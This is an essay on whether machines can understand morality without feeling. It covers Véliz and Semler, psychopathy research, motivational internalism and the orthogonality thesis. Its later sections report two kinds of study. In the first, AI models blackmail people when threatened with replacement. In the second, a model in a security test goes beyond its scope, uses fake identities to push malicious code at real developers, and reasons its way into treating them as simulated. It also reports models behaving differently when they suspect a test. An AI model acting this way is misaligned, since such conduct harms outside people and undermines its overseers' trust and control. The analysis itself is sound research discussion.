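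Deception is the clearest case. Suppose the woman's daughter rings and the robot replies, "She's resting in the kitchen." The statement is true, but it is deceptive if the robot says it to make the daughter believe nothing has happened. A system that only checked sentences against the facts would miss this deception, and it would also condemn false statements that were honest mistakes.

Consent depends on what a person thinks she is agreeing to. The woman is happy for a nurse to look at her wrist, but she may not realise that the nurse will send a report to her family. If she doesn't, her consent to the examination does not cover the report. A robot would have to notice that she doesn't know about the report to recognise this.

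To recognise negligence, a system must consider what someone knew and what they ought to have foreseen. Two carers might each give a patient a tablet that causes a severe allergic reaction. One had read about the allergy in the patient's notes and forgotten it, while the other had no way of finding out. The harm is the same, but only the first carer was negligent. A carer who never opened the notes may be negligent too, so the system must also judge what a careful person in the same position would have checked.

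## Whether understanding wrongness requires feeling or consciousness

A care robot with a good causal model could predict how a bruised wrist will heal and when the patient will wince. If the robot feels nothing, though, it does not know what it is like for a wrist to hurt. Some philosophers think this gap would stop it from understanding why hurting her is wrong, however much else it knew. Their argument has three premises:

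1. To understand why cruelty is wrong, one must grasp what pain is.
2. To grasp what pain is, one must have felt something.
3. Machines feel nothing.
4. So machines cannot understand why cruelty is wrong.

Philosophers call the felt side of experience phenomenal consciousness. Sentience usually means the pleasant or unpleasant part of it, such as enjoying the sun or having a headache.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the fullest defence of the argument. She admits she cannot prove the third premise, but says she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she sees too little evidence of feeling in either case. Her opponents mostly accept this premise for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

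Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about understanding. It does not settle whether a machine without feelings could behave reliably or be held responsible for its actions, although writers on both sides often move between these questions.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would protect vulnerable people or betray them, just as its human double would, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in one respect, since they make decisions that harm and benefit people without being conscious.

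A moral zombie standing on a woman's foot might move when she says it is hurting her and asks it to get off. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain and so doesn't know what she is complaining about. When people consider doing something that might injure someone, they remember what pain is like and may flinch at the thought. They don't need to have felt the same pain; a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth because he has been hurt in other ways.

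Véliz also follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move people to act morally. She says values are at most items on a list for a machine that feels nothing, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value" and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. This claim is much broader than the numbered argument because it rules out acting from fairness or loyalty as well as from concern about pain.

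Véliz also doubts that machines without feelings will ever match human moral judgement in practice. A programmer who wanted an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the child cries. This is a sound warning about proxies, but it has little to do with feeling, because a robot that felt pain could also make the mistake of judging suffering by tears.

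Véliz's main example counts against the idea that reliable conduct requires feeling. A zombie feels nothing but behaves exactly as its human double does, so if the double is dependably kind to patients, the zombie is too. Véliz could reply that nobody knows how to build a zombie, and that engineers may be unable to produce such good conduct without also producing feelings. She may be right, but that is a prediction about engineering, which her argument about grasping pain does not support.

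### Moral emotions and moral judgement

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that moral understanding requires emotions, not merely sensations such as pain. In his comparison with colour, as Semler recounts it, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours are calming, because they calm people through the way they look. In his view, someone likewise cannot fully use the concept "morally wrong" without a firm grasp of when certain emotions are appropriate. *The heart of an AI* similarly supposes that AI cannot at present develop a moral sense because it cannot feel emotions such as sympathy.

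In a 2015 argument against autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser claimed that robots could not make moral judgements even in principle. They relied on the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that morality cannot be written down as a set of rules. They left open what else moral judgement requires, but mentioned conscious experience as a plausible candidate. Semler answers that if the problem is that morality cannot be codified, it lies in how people program machines, not in the machines' lack of consciousness.

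### Semler's reply

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and people often have these without feeling anything in particular. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this does not feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing.

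Pain is the hardest case for Semler's account of moral concepts, and she accepts that a robot without consciousness would lack part of the concept. But she distinguishes between the first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, and a third-person concept, which people use to think about other people's pain. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them. She adds that nobody has the whole of any concept, and that people can know what sandpaper is without having touched it.

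She gives a similar answer to Rodogno. It would be strange to say that the blind woman has no concept of red. The woman can also learn that blue calms people, find out how this happens in the brain, and guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

In Semler's account, responding to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters morally, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. People often notice an injury through sympathy, but they can also learn of it from a description, and so could a robot. Emotions sometimes worsen people's judgement, as when a frightened soldier shoots too soon.

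Semler goes through the six abilities Hills associates with moral understanding and finds none that requires consciousness. Sliwa allows several routes to moral understanding, so Semler infers that a system without feelings would lack one but could use others.

### What the robot would be missing

Semler's critics can grant that nobody needs to have had a particular experience to understand why it matters. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one is morally important, and people know that it is wrong to torment an octopus even though they have no idea what its suffering is like. But all these people have felt something. Véliz holds that some experience of pleasure and pain, however limited, lets people understand why other experiences matter. Semler calls this the idea that moral understanding needs a "kernel" of experience.

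Semler replies that this kernel of experience explains less than it seems to. A woman who has occasionally been sad does not thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend might fairly resent her for claiming to. If small experiences don't let us understand large ones, it is unclear how a few pains and pleasures could let us understand all of morality. Semler asks her opponents to explain why only feeling could provide this understanding. She admits that her own view is partly speculative, since nobody has yet met a being that understands morality without being conscious.

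Her opponents can reply that pain is a special case. For many wrongs, such as breaking a promise, a robot could completely describe what makes the act wrong. For cruelty, that includes how the pain feels. Semler's robot knows three things about pain: people want it to stop, it changes behaviour in certain ways, and causing it is bad. The first is also true of a dull speech, the second is about pain's effects, and the third is the verdict the robot is supposed to understand. So the robot may have the right sentence without grasping what makes it true, as Eleanor did when she accepted that meat-eating was wrong because farms are cruel.

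This seems to be the best objection to Semler, and it makes it plausible that the robot would lack some knowledge. It is less clear that the robot would lack an ability. Eleanor's ignorance showed when somebody asked her about fish, but the robot might answer such questions well. It might work out that a patient with dementia who has stopped using her left hand is probably in pain, and that a brief injection is worth the sting. If it did so in every case anyone could devise, it would meet most of Hills's definition but still lack the detailed acquaintance with a wrong that Orwell gained at the hanging, which matters in Sliwa's account. Whether to call this understanding then depends partly on which definition one chooses.

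The zombie thought experiment does not show how likely any of this is. A zombie's brain is physically identical to a human's, so the zombie is bound to use moral concepts as people do. A machine built quite differently might not, and only its behaviour in unfamiliar cases would show whether its third-person knowledge of pain is good enough.

Semler also denies that a robot needs feelings to motivate it. People often help others to feel good or avoid guilt, but few philosophers think these are their only motives. For Semler, a robot could want people to be well off, in the sense of having a goal that leads it to help them. Véliz rejects this use of "want". In her view, describing a machine as driven towards a goal is only a manner of speaking, because nothing pulls it towards the goal. They agree on what such a robot might do, but not on whether having the goal amounts to caring.

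### Evidence from psychopathy

No known person lacks all feeling, so the closest human evidence comes from people with psychopathy, a condition whose traits include a lack of guilt, remorse and sympathy. If learning what is wrong requires feeling for others, psychopaths should have gaps in their moral knowledge. If such feeling is necessary only for caring about it, they should know as much as anyone else but still act badly.

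Many studies of this question use a task for children that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began developing in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a researcher describes a child who hits another child, or one who wears pyjamas to school. The researcher then asks why the act is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school. A moral transgression, such as hitting, stays wrong even if the teacher allows it, and children usually say it is wrong because it harms the victim. A conventional transgression, such as wearing pyjamas to school, is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Most children respond differently to the two kinds by their fourth birthday.

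*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes a 1995 study in which the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They failed to draw the distinction. But *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the sample was small and that the patients tended to err by saying that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. The usual explanation for the failure is that people who do not empathise with victims cannot see suffering as a reason that holds whatever an authority says, and so cannot tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

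That explanation would support the argument from feeling, but it fits the direction of the errors poorly. Someone who sees nothing special about a victim's suffering might be expected to treat hitting like wearing pyjamas, as fine once the teacher permits it. These patients instead treated mere conventions like moral rules. One possible reason is that people in custody want to look reformed, and condemning everything is a safe way to do so.

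Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to reduce such strategic answers in their 2012 study, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* They gave a forced-choice version of the task to 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and compared them with healthy people outside prison. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral from conventional transgressions, which undermines the claim that psychopaths in general cannot tell the difference. Some narrower components of the score did help to explain performance, as did characteristics unrelated to psychopathy, so some aspects of psychopathy may still affect the ability.

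If Blair's result holds, weak feeling for others interferes with learning which wrongs are moral. If the 2012 result is more reliable, as its larger sample and design suggest, people with little feeling for others can learn which wrongs are moral but probably lack concern about the difference. The title of a 2013 study by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, states a finding that fits the second interpretation.

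Other results are less clear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and so may miss a deficit in how people judge causing distress. Its researchers separated emotional distress from physical harm and found that psychopathy did affect some judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews an American online study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat from others both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's.

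This may have little bearing on machines, because psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure. They therefore satisfy the second premise of the argument, and studying them tests the role of sympathy rather than of consciousness. Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, so a sentient psychopath who is not a full moral agent is no counterexample. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that moral emotions may require some minimum sensitivity to pain. Semler thinks psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand morality but don't act on it. If they are not moral agents at all, she adds, the cause could be their poor control over their decisions rather than their lack of sympathy.

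Philosophers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing psychopaths with autistic people, but they reach opposite conclusions because they describe autism differently. Semler reports that Jeanette Kennett believes autistic people lack empathy but reason well about morality, which would show that empathy is unnecessary. Elisa Aaltola believes autistic people are weaker at representing what others feel, while psychopaths are weaker at sharing it, and she concludes that sharing feelings is what matters.

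The task also measures less than moral understanding. The psychologists Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt have argued that people outside the West count many more acts as moral wrongs than Turiel's definition allows. A person could also learn which acts belong in which group from other people's reactions, without grasping why hitting is wrong, and a language model could learn this from text in much the same way. The 2012 result therefore gives some support to the view that machines can acquire moral knowledge without feeling, but much less to the view that they can acquire understanding.

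### Whether a competent machine would refute sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement rests on emotion. Lazar asks whether a machine with moral competence but no feelings would be a counterexample to it. He also asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if a model's moral judgements turned out to depend on circuits that function like emotions.

The answer depends largely on what "rests on" means. Some sentimentalists hold that to judge an act wrong *is* to feel, or be disposed to feel, something like anger or guilt about it. A machine that made genuine moral judgements without feeling anything would refute this view. Defenders of the view could reply that the machine was only predicting what people with feelings would judge. But they would then have to accept that a machine can dependably do the right thing without making moral judgements, which would count against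 the reliability claim.

A more modest sentimentalist holds that without emotions, people would have had no morality to learn. Moral reasoning by today's language models could not refute this, however good it was, because the models learned from text written by people with emotions. They may have picked up distinctions that only creatures with feelings would have drawn. Refuting the modest view would take a case such as a group of unfeeling machines working out a morality without human examples.

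Circuits that function like emotions would only partly support sentimentalism. Suppose a model judged cruelty well, but judged it badly when researchers suppressed an internal state like sympathy. This would be evidence that moral judgement needs something with the *function* of an emotion, perhaps to direct attention to the victim. It would not show whether the state has to be felt, which is what Véliz and Semler disagree about.

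### Feeling and responsibility

Véliz's case is strongest on responsibility. If an algorithm steers poor people towards worthless and expensive degrees, nobody thinks of punishing it or asking it for compensation. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. Véliz worries that blaming the machine would let the people who designed and deployed it escape blame, and make them more reckless.

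That is a good reason not to treat machines as scapegoats, but a weak reason to think they lack understanding. A company could be fully to blame for what its robot did even if the robot understood morality perfectly, much as an employer can be at fault for an employee's conduct. Semler separates the elements of responsibility more carefully. Praise meant to make someone happy would be wasted on a robot without feelings, but the robot could still have done the right thing for the right reason. A zombie that has hurt somebody could explain why the act was wrong and offer to compensate the victim, and Semler sees no clear reason why being unable to share the victim's pain should excuse it. She concedes that people who base responsibility on emotion will disagree.

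Blaming a robot may be useful even when punishing it is not. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots able to make moral distinctions should also be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond to them properly, since they are certain to make mistakes. Blame used this way is a kind of correction, so a robot must be teachable to learn from it but does not have to feel hurt.

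Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a different objection, that a weapon without moral judgement cannot kill for the right reasons even when it picks the right target. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, whom people would be uneasy about sending to war even if he fought well. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) replies that human soldiers do not always act ideally either, and that autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that their objection could be outweighed if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so they accept that a machine could be more reliable than a person while lacking what they think moral judgement requires.

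In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. In her view, delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. She also thinks that a future machine could be a full moral agent and still be unfit for some roles because it is not conscious. If the care robot told the woman's children about her fall against her wishes, it might explain exactly how it had wronged her and never do it again, but she might still want an apology from someone who was sorry.

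## Knowing what is right without acting on it

A care robot might also explain how it had wronged the woman and then message her children again the next day. This would not refute the reliability claim, which is only that dependable right conduct *requires* moral understanding. But a developer trying to give a robot moral understanding will want to know whether good conduct comes with it. Philosophers have long argued about whether it does in people, and in recent tests language models have done things that they themselves call wrong.

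### The amoralist

Suppose Greta manages her elderly uncle's savings and quietly takes some of the money. She agrees that this is wrong, can say why, and would recognise a subtler version of the same wrong in someone else, but she doesn't care. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Unlike a weak-willed thief, who reluctantly gives in to temptation, Greta judges that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it.

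Internalists about moral motivation deny that anyone could be quite like Greta. They hold that sincerely judging an act to be wrong brings at least some motivation not to do it, though other desires may be stronger. Externalists hold that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have something else, such as sympathy or a wish to do right. The externalist philosopher David Brink argued in the 1980s that the amoralist is conceivable, and that internalists cannot take seriously a person who accepts what morality requires and asks why she should care.

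Internalists usually answer that Greta does not really judge stealing to be wrong. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means "what other people call wrong". Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares the amoralist with someone blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a device, like the woman in Rodogno's example. Using a word reliably does not show that the speaker has the concept. The comparison fits language models well, since they learned the word "wrong" from other people's use of it. But Greta can apply the word to cases that nobody has classified, which is hard to explain if she is only reporting what others say.

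Depression is a more ordinary difficulty for internalists. A severely depressed man may know that he ought to visit a sick friend and have no motivation to go. Smith allows for this by weakening the internalist claim: anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This version is easier to defend, but it gives a developer little assurance that a machine's moral judgements will motivate it, because nothing guarantees that the machine will be rational in this sense.

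Smith also objects to externalism. When an argument changes a decent person's mind about how to vote, their motivation usually changes with it. Externalists can explain this by saying that decent people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith calls this desire a fetish, because good people care directly about their friends and about fairness. A developer might still want a machine to have it, since correcting the machine's moral beliefs would then correct its conduct. But mistaken moral beliefs would guide its conduct just as reliably. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to hand Jim over, and he would have done so if he had wanted above all to do whatever he judged right.

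### Whether full understanding already moves a person

McDowell argues that a moral judgement can move someone to act without a separate desire. When a kind woman sees that her friend needs company tonight, seeing the situation that way is enough to explain why she goes. On this view, somebody who stays at home cannot have seen it in quite the same way. If he seems to know just as well what his friend needs, McDowell thinks his desire for a quiet evening has kept him from seeing that need clearly.

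The usual reply is that this builds motivation into the definition of understanding. If a robot described the woman's situation perfectly and then betrayed her confidence, McDowell could say that it had not fully understood, and he could say the same of any other counterexample. Understanding would then be sufficient for right conduct, but only because nobody could say that a robot understood until they had seen how it acted. Hills's definition is more useful here because none of her six abilities is a motive, so it leaves open whether someone who has them all will act well.

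McDowell's remark about blurred attention is harder to dismiss because observers could check it. If competing desires distort how people see their situation, wrongdoers should tend to misdescribe it in ways that suit them. But Greta can admit that the money is her uncle's and take it anyway.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Writers on AI have their own version of the amoralist. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

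Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis, though it sounds like externalism, could be true even if internalists are right. Moral truths might motivate any fully rational agent, but a machine could lack something that such rationality requires and still plan very well. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it leaves open how often real training would produce such a machine.

Rob Bensinger used a similar idea to answer a common objection to worries about AI. The objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, Bensinger agreed that it would know, but denied that this would make it safe. The argument goes roughly as follows:

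1. Programmers have to give a system its goals while it is still too limited to understand human values.
2. As it becomes more capable, it learns what people value, including where its own goals differ from what the programmers intended.
3. It uses this knowledge to pursue the goals it already has, which give it no reason to adopt better ones.

A system whose goal is to produce smiles might work out that its makers wanted people to be happy and still go on producing smiles.

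Language models have undermined the first premise. Pretraining already gives them a grasp of what people value, so a developer can ask for what a considerate person would do without defining it. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 was evidence against earlier claims about how hard it would be to specify human values, which he attributed to Bostrom, Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting a system to pursue them. But Barnett was also arguing that people can now ask a model about values and use its answer, for example to score another system's behaviour.

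Barnett seems right that this removes one obstacle. An AI grader that checks replies against a constitution is a working example, and nobody in 2013 could have built one. But a well-specified goal only gives training a target. A model that knows which values its grader checks for can score well because it shares those values or because it has learned to produce what the grader rewards, and the scores may look the same. GPT-4's good answers are not evidence for or against the third step of Bensinger's argument, which is about what a system does with its knowledge.

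### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons and so to know which actions they support, from practical competence, the disposition to act accordingly. Greta has plenty of analytical competence but no practical competence. Lazar points out that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it.

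The opposite case is someone who is terrible at understanding reasons but instinctively does the right thing. Too much moral reasoning can be a fault. Lazar borrows the phrase "one thought too many" from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. The man has one thought too many if he stops to check that morality permits him to choose her.

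Most of Lazar's own research has measured analytical competence, which he describes as a bet that it will prove a good route to practical competence. He thinks coherence links the two. A model can easily justify either side of a question, so its justifications predict its behaviour only if they cohere with one another and with its dispositions to act. Lazar's group found that models' stated preferences were less coherent on subjects that seemed remote from their alignment training. He suspects, though the group has not yet tested this, that in unfamiliar situations a model can lose the character its developers gave it and revert to the jumble of characters that pretraining produced. Such a model might be thoughtful in conversation but behave quite differently halfway through a long technical job.

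### Calling an act unethical and doing it

The best-known examples of models doing what they had judged to be wrong come from Anthropic's original agentic misalignment tests, published in 2025. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, justified it by the risk of being replaced or the importance of their goal, and then sent the threat. Telling the models not to harm people or exploit personal information made such behaviour less common but did not end it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs where it had written that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it had written that it was probably in a test. This is the opposite of what one would expect if it had blackmailed people because it believed the scenario was fictional.

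These examples may be weaker evidence than they seem, and a case with a real victim would be more convincing. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. A villain in a thriller often knows that blackmail is wrong, so the word "unethical" could be part of the character rather than a judgement the model ignored. Researchers also designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic advises caution about the rates in its 2026 follow-up because the search deliberately looked for interesting failures.

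### An attack on a real software project

Such a case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could attack computer systems. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

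In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into unconnected developers' software project, using fake accounts to press them to accept it. The developers refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The circumstances were unusual. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and that the model tried permitted methods before it turned to the project.

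Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for thinking so, we could learn little about morality from the case, because attacking an imaginary developer wrongs nobody. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

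After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions in place, it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run. The researchers then added a section ordering it not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

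They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind and looked at the reasons the models gave when they held back:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
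| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it said that the results it was getting were fabricated. The last two rows, for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, are more instructive. The two models have equally clean records, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, and it did attack in the replays of the original incident. Its restraint resembles the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper.

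### Indifference or inattention

One explanation of these results is that Mythos 5, like Greta or Bensinger's genie, understands that the attack would harm someone but is indifferent to the harm. The other is that the model is inattentive, and doesn't use its understanding while it works. Aristotle explained some human wrongdoing in the second way. He distinguished having knowledge from using it, and compared people overcome by a strong desire to a drunk man reciting the verses of Empedocles. The man may know the poem well when sober, but the words don't affect him while he is drunk.

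The models often failed to raise the subject because of inattention. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks in the replays included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking a model directly raises the subject for it, so its answer shows what it can work out when prompted, which may be more than it had worked out before acting.

Bot Mutiny describes replays by Anthropic that support this explanation up to a point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early in the run. The figure dropped to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark into the model's earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. A wholly indifferent system would have had no reason to change course.

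These replays seem to conflict with AISI's, in which 16 facts about a real maintainer made no difference. The experiments differed in two ways that might explain this. AISI put evidence into a summary and left the model to draw the conclusion, while Anthropic put the conclusion into the model's own reasoning. AISI also started later, when the model was about to submit its code. Timing clearly matters. When Anthropic's replays started in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

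Inattention cannot easily explain those late replays, or the three runs in which the model attacked despite an order not to. It also does not fit the blackmail tests, where the model sometimes wrote out the moral objection in its reasoning just before committing blackmail.

The strangest evidence is how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. The model also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was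 simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence had not changed. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so they don't seem to result from a simple lack of ability.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and it is close to what McDowell's account of blurred attention would predict. Greta would not bother with such arguments. In 17% of its answers, the model even reasoned that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so its target could not be a stranger. The premise was morally sound and showed a kind of understanding, but the model used it to excuse the attack.

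The model may not have had anything like a conscience to get round. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning whose conclusions let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports them. A model trained this way would produce convenient arguments even if it cared about nothing. They admit that their evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they lack details of the training. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

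A better test would have the model itself answer the question about harm immediately before acting, with its answer still in view. Inattention would be the more likely explanation if the model then stopped, and indifference if it answered correctly but attacked anyway.

The explanations may also both be partly true. Anthropic wrote that in a similar incident Mythos 5 disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it also showed "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless driver doesn't want to hurt anyone and would slow down if he saw a child in the road, but he thinks too little about the risk and gives it too little weight when he does think about it. Recklessness seems the best description of a model that usually holds back when its reasoning mentions the victims early on, but hardly ever holds back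 once the attack is under way.

Later Anthropic models attacked much less often. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they suspected a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the invented scenarios, and the newer models considered this much more often.

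The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is inattention, developers could train a model to stop before any drastic step and ask who might be affected, the habit Locke wanted parents to teach their children. In the advice experiments, Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's own conduct by training it to reason about other people's dilemmas, which gives some reason for hope. If the problem is indifference, the model would pause, recognise the harm and act anyway, so developers would have to change what it pursues.

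## How to test whether a model understands or imitates

The evidence that Mythos 5 understood the harm in its attack came from its answers to questions. But a model can answer moral questions well without understanding them, because its training text contains so many good answers. To distinguish understanding from imitation, researchers need tests on which the two would produce different results.

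### The Moral Turing Test

A computer passes Alan Turing's original test if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a version limited to moral discussion. A machine could fail this version by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide which answers are morally better and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

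Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They paired the best student answer about each act with the first answer GPT-4 produced. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs without knowing that a computer had written some of the answers. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but no more compassionate. The advantage was modest, since GPT-4 won on average about three more of the ten pairs than it lost on intelligence, and about one more on virtue.

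The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of the judges correctly identified that answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. The judges may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better, but most also mentioned their wording and length.

The judges' approval is good evidence of moral performance but weak evidence of moral competence. Many texts explain why armed robbery is wrong, and a model could adapt one. The judges saw only one finished paragraph about each act, so they could not change the case and see whether the answer changed. Lazar suggests that doubters put their own dilemmas to the best models, and expects the answers to be more sensible than most people's. This is a better test because a doubter's own dilemma is less likely to have appeared in the training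 text, but it still depends on a reader liking the answer.

### Questions that imitation gets wrong

The facsimile problem is that a model may merely imitate moral reasoning. One remedy proposed in the *Nature* paper on moral competence is to write adversarial questions that models have not seen before, and that a model will get wrong if it only predicts what people want to hear (UAB Reporter, 2026).

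In the paper's example, an infertile man's father donates sperm to the man's wife, so the man will raise his own half-brother. A model that judged by resemblance to other stories might condemn this as incest. *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, describes two versions of a similar case. In one, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Someone who understands what is wrong with the deception in the first version should notice that the second involves no deception.

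One correct answer is weak evidence of competence, so researchers can also change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when that detail is added. It should not change its verdict when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday, because the day is morally irrelevant. Researchers also need to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same question.

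Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. Most existing tests could not show whether a system has it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that these tests mainly check whether models match human judgements.

### Noticing what matters

Writers of test questions often make the model's task easier by leaving out morally irrelevant details and describing what remains with words like "steal" and "lie". Kilov and colleagues tested models without this help. In each of two experiments, they gave 12 cases to ordinary people and to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person and model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 judges in each experiment then compared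 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

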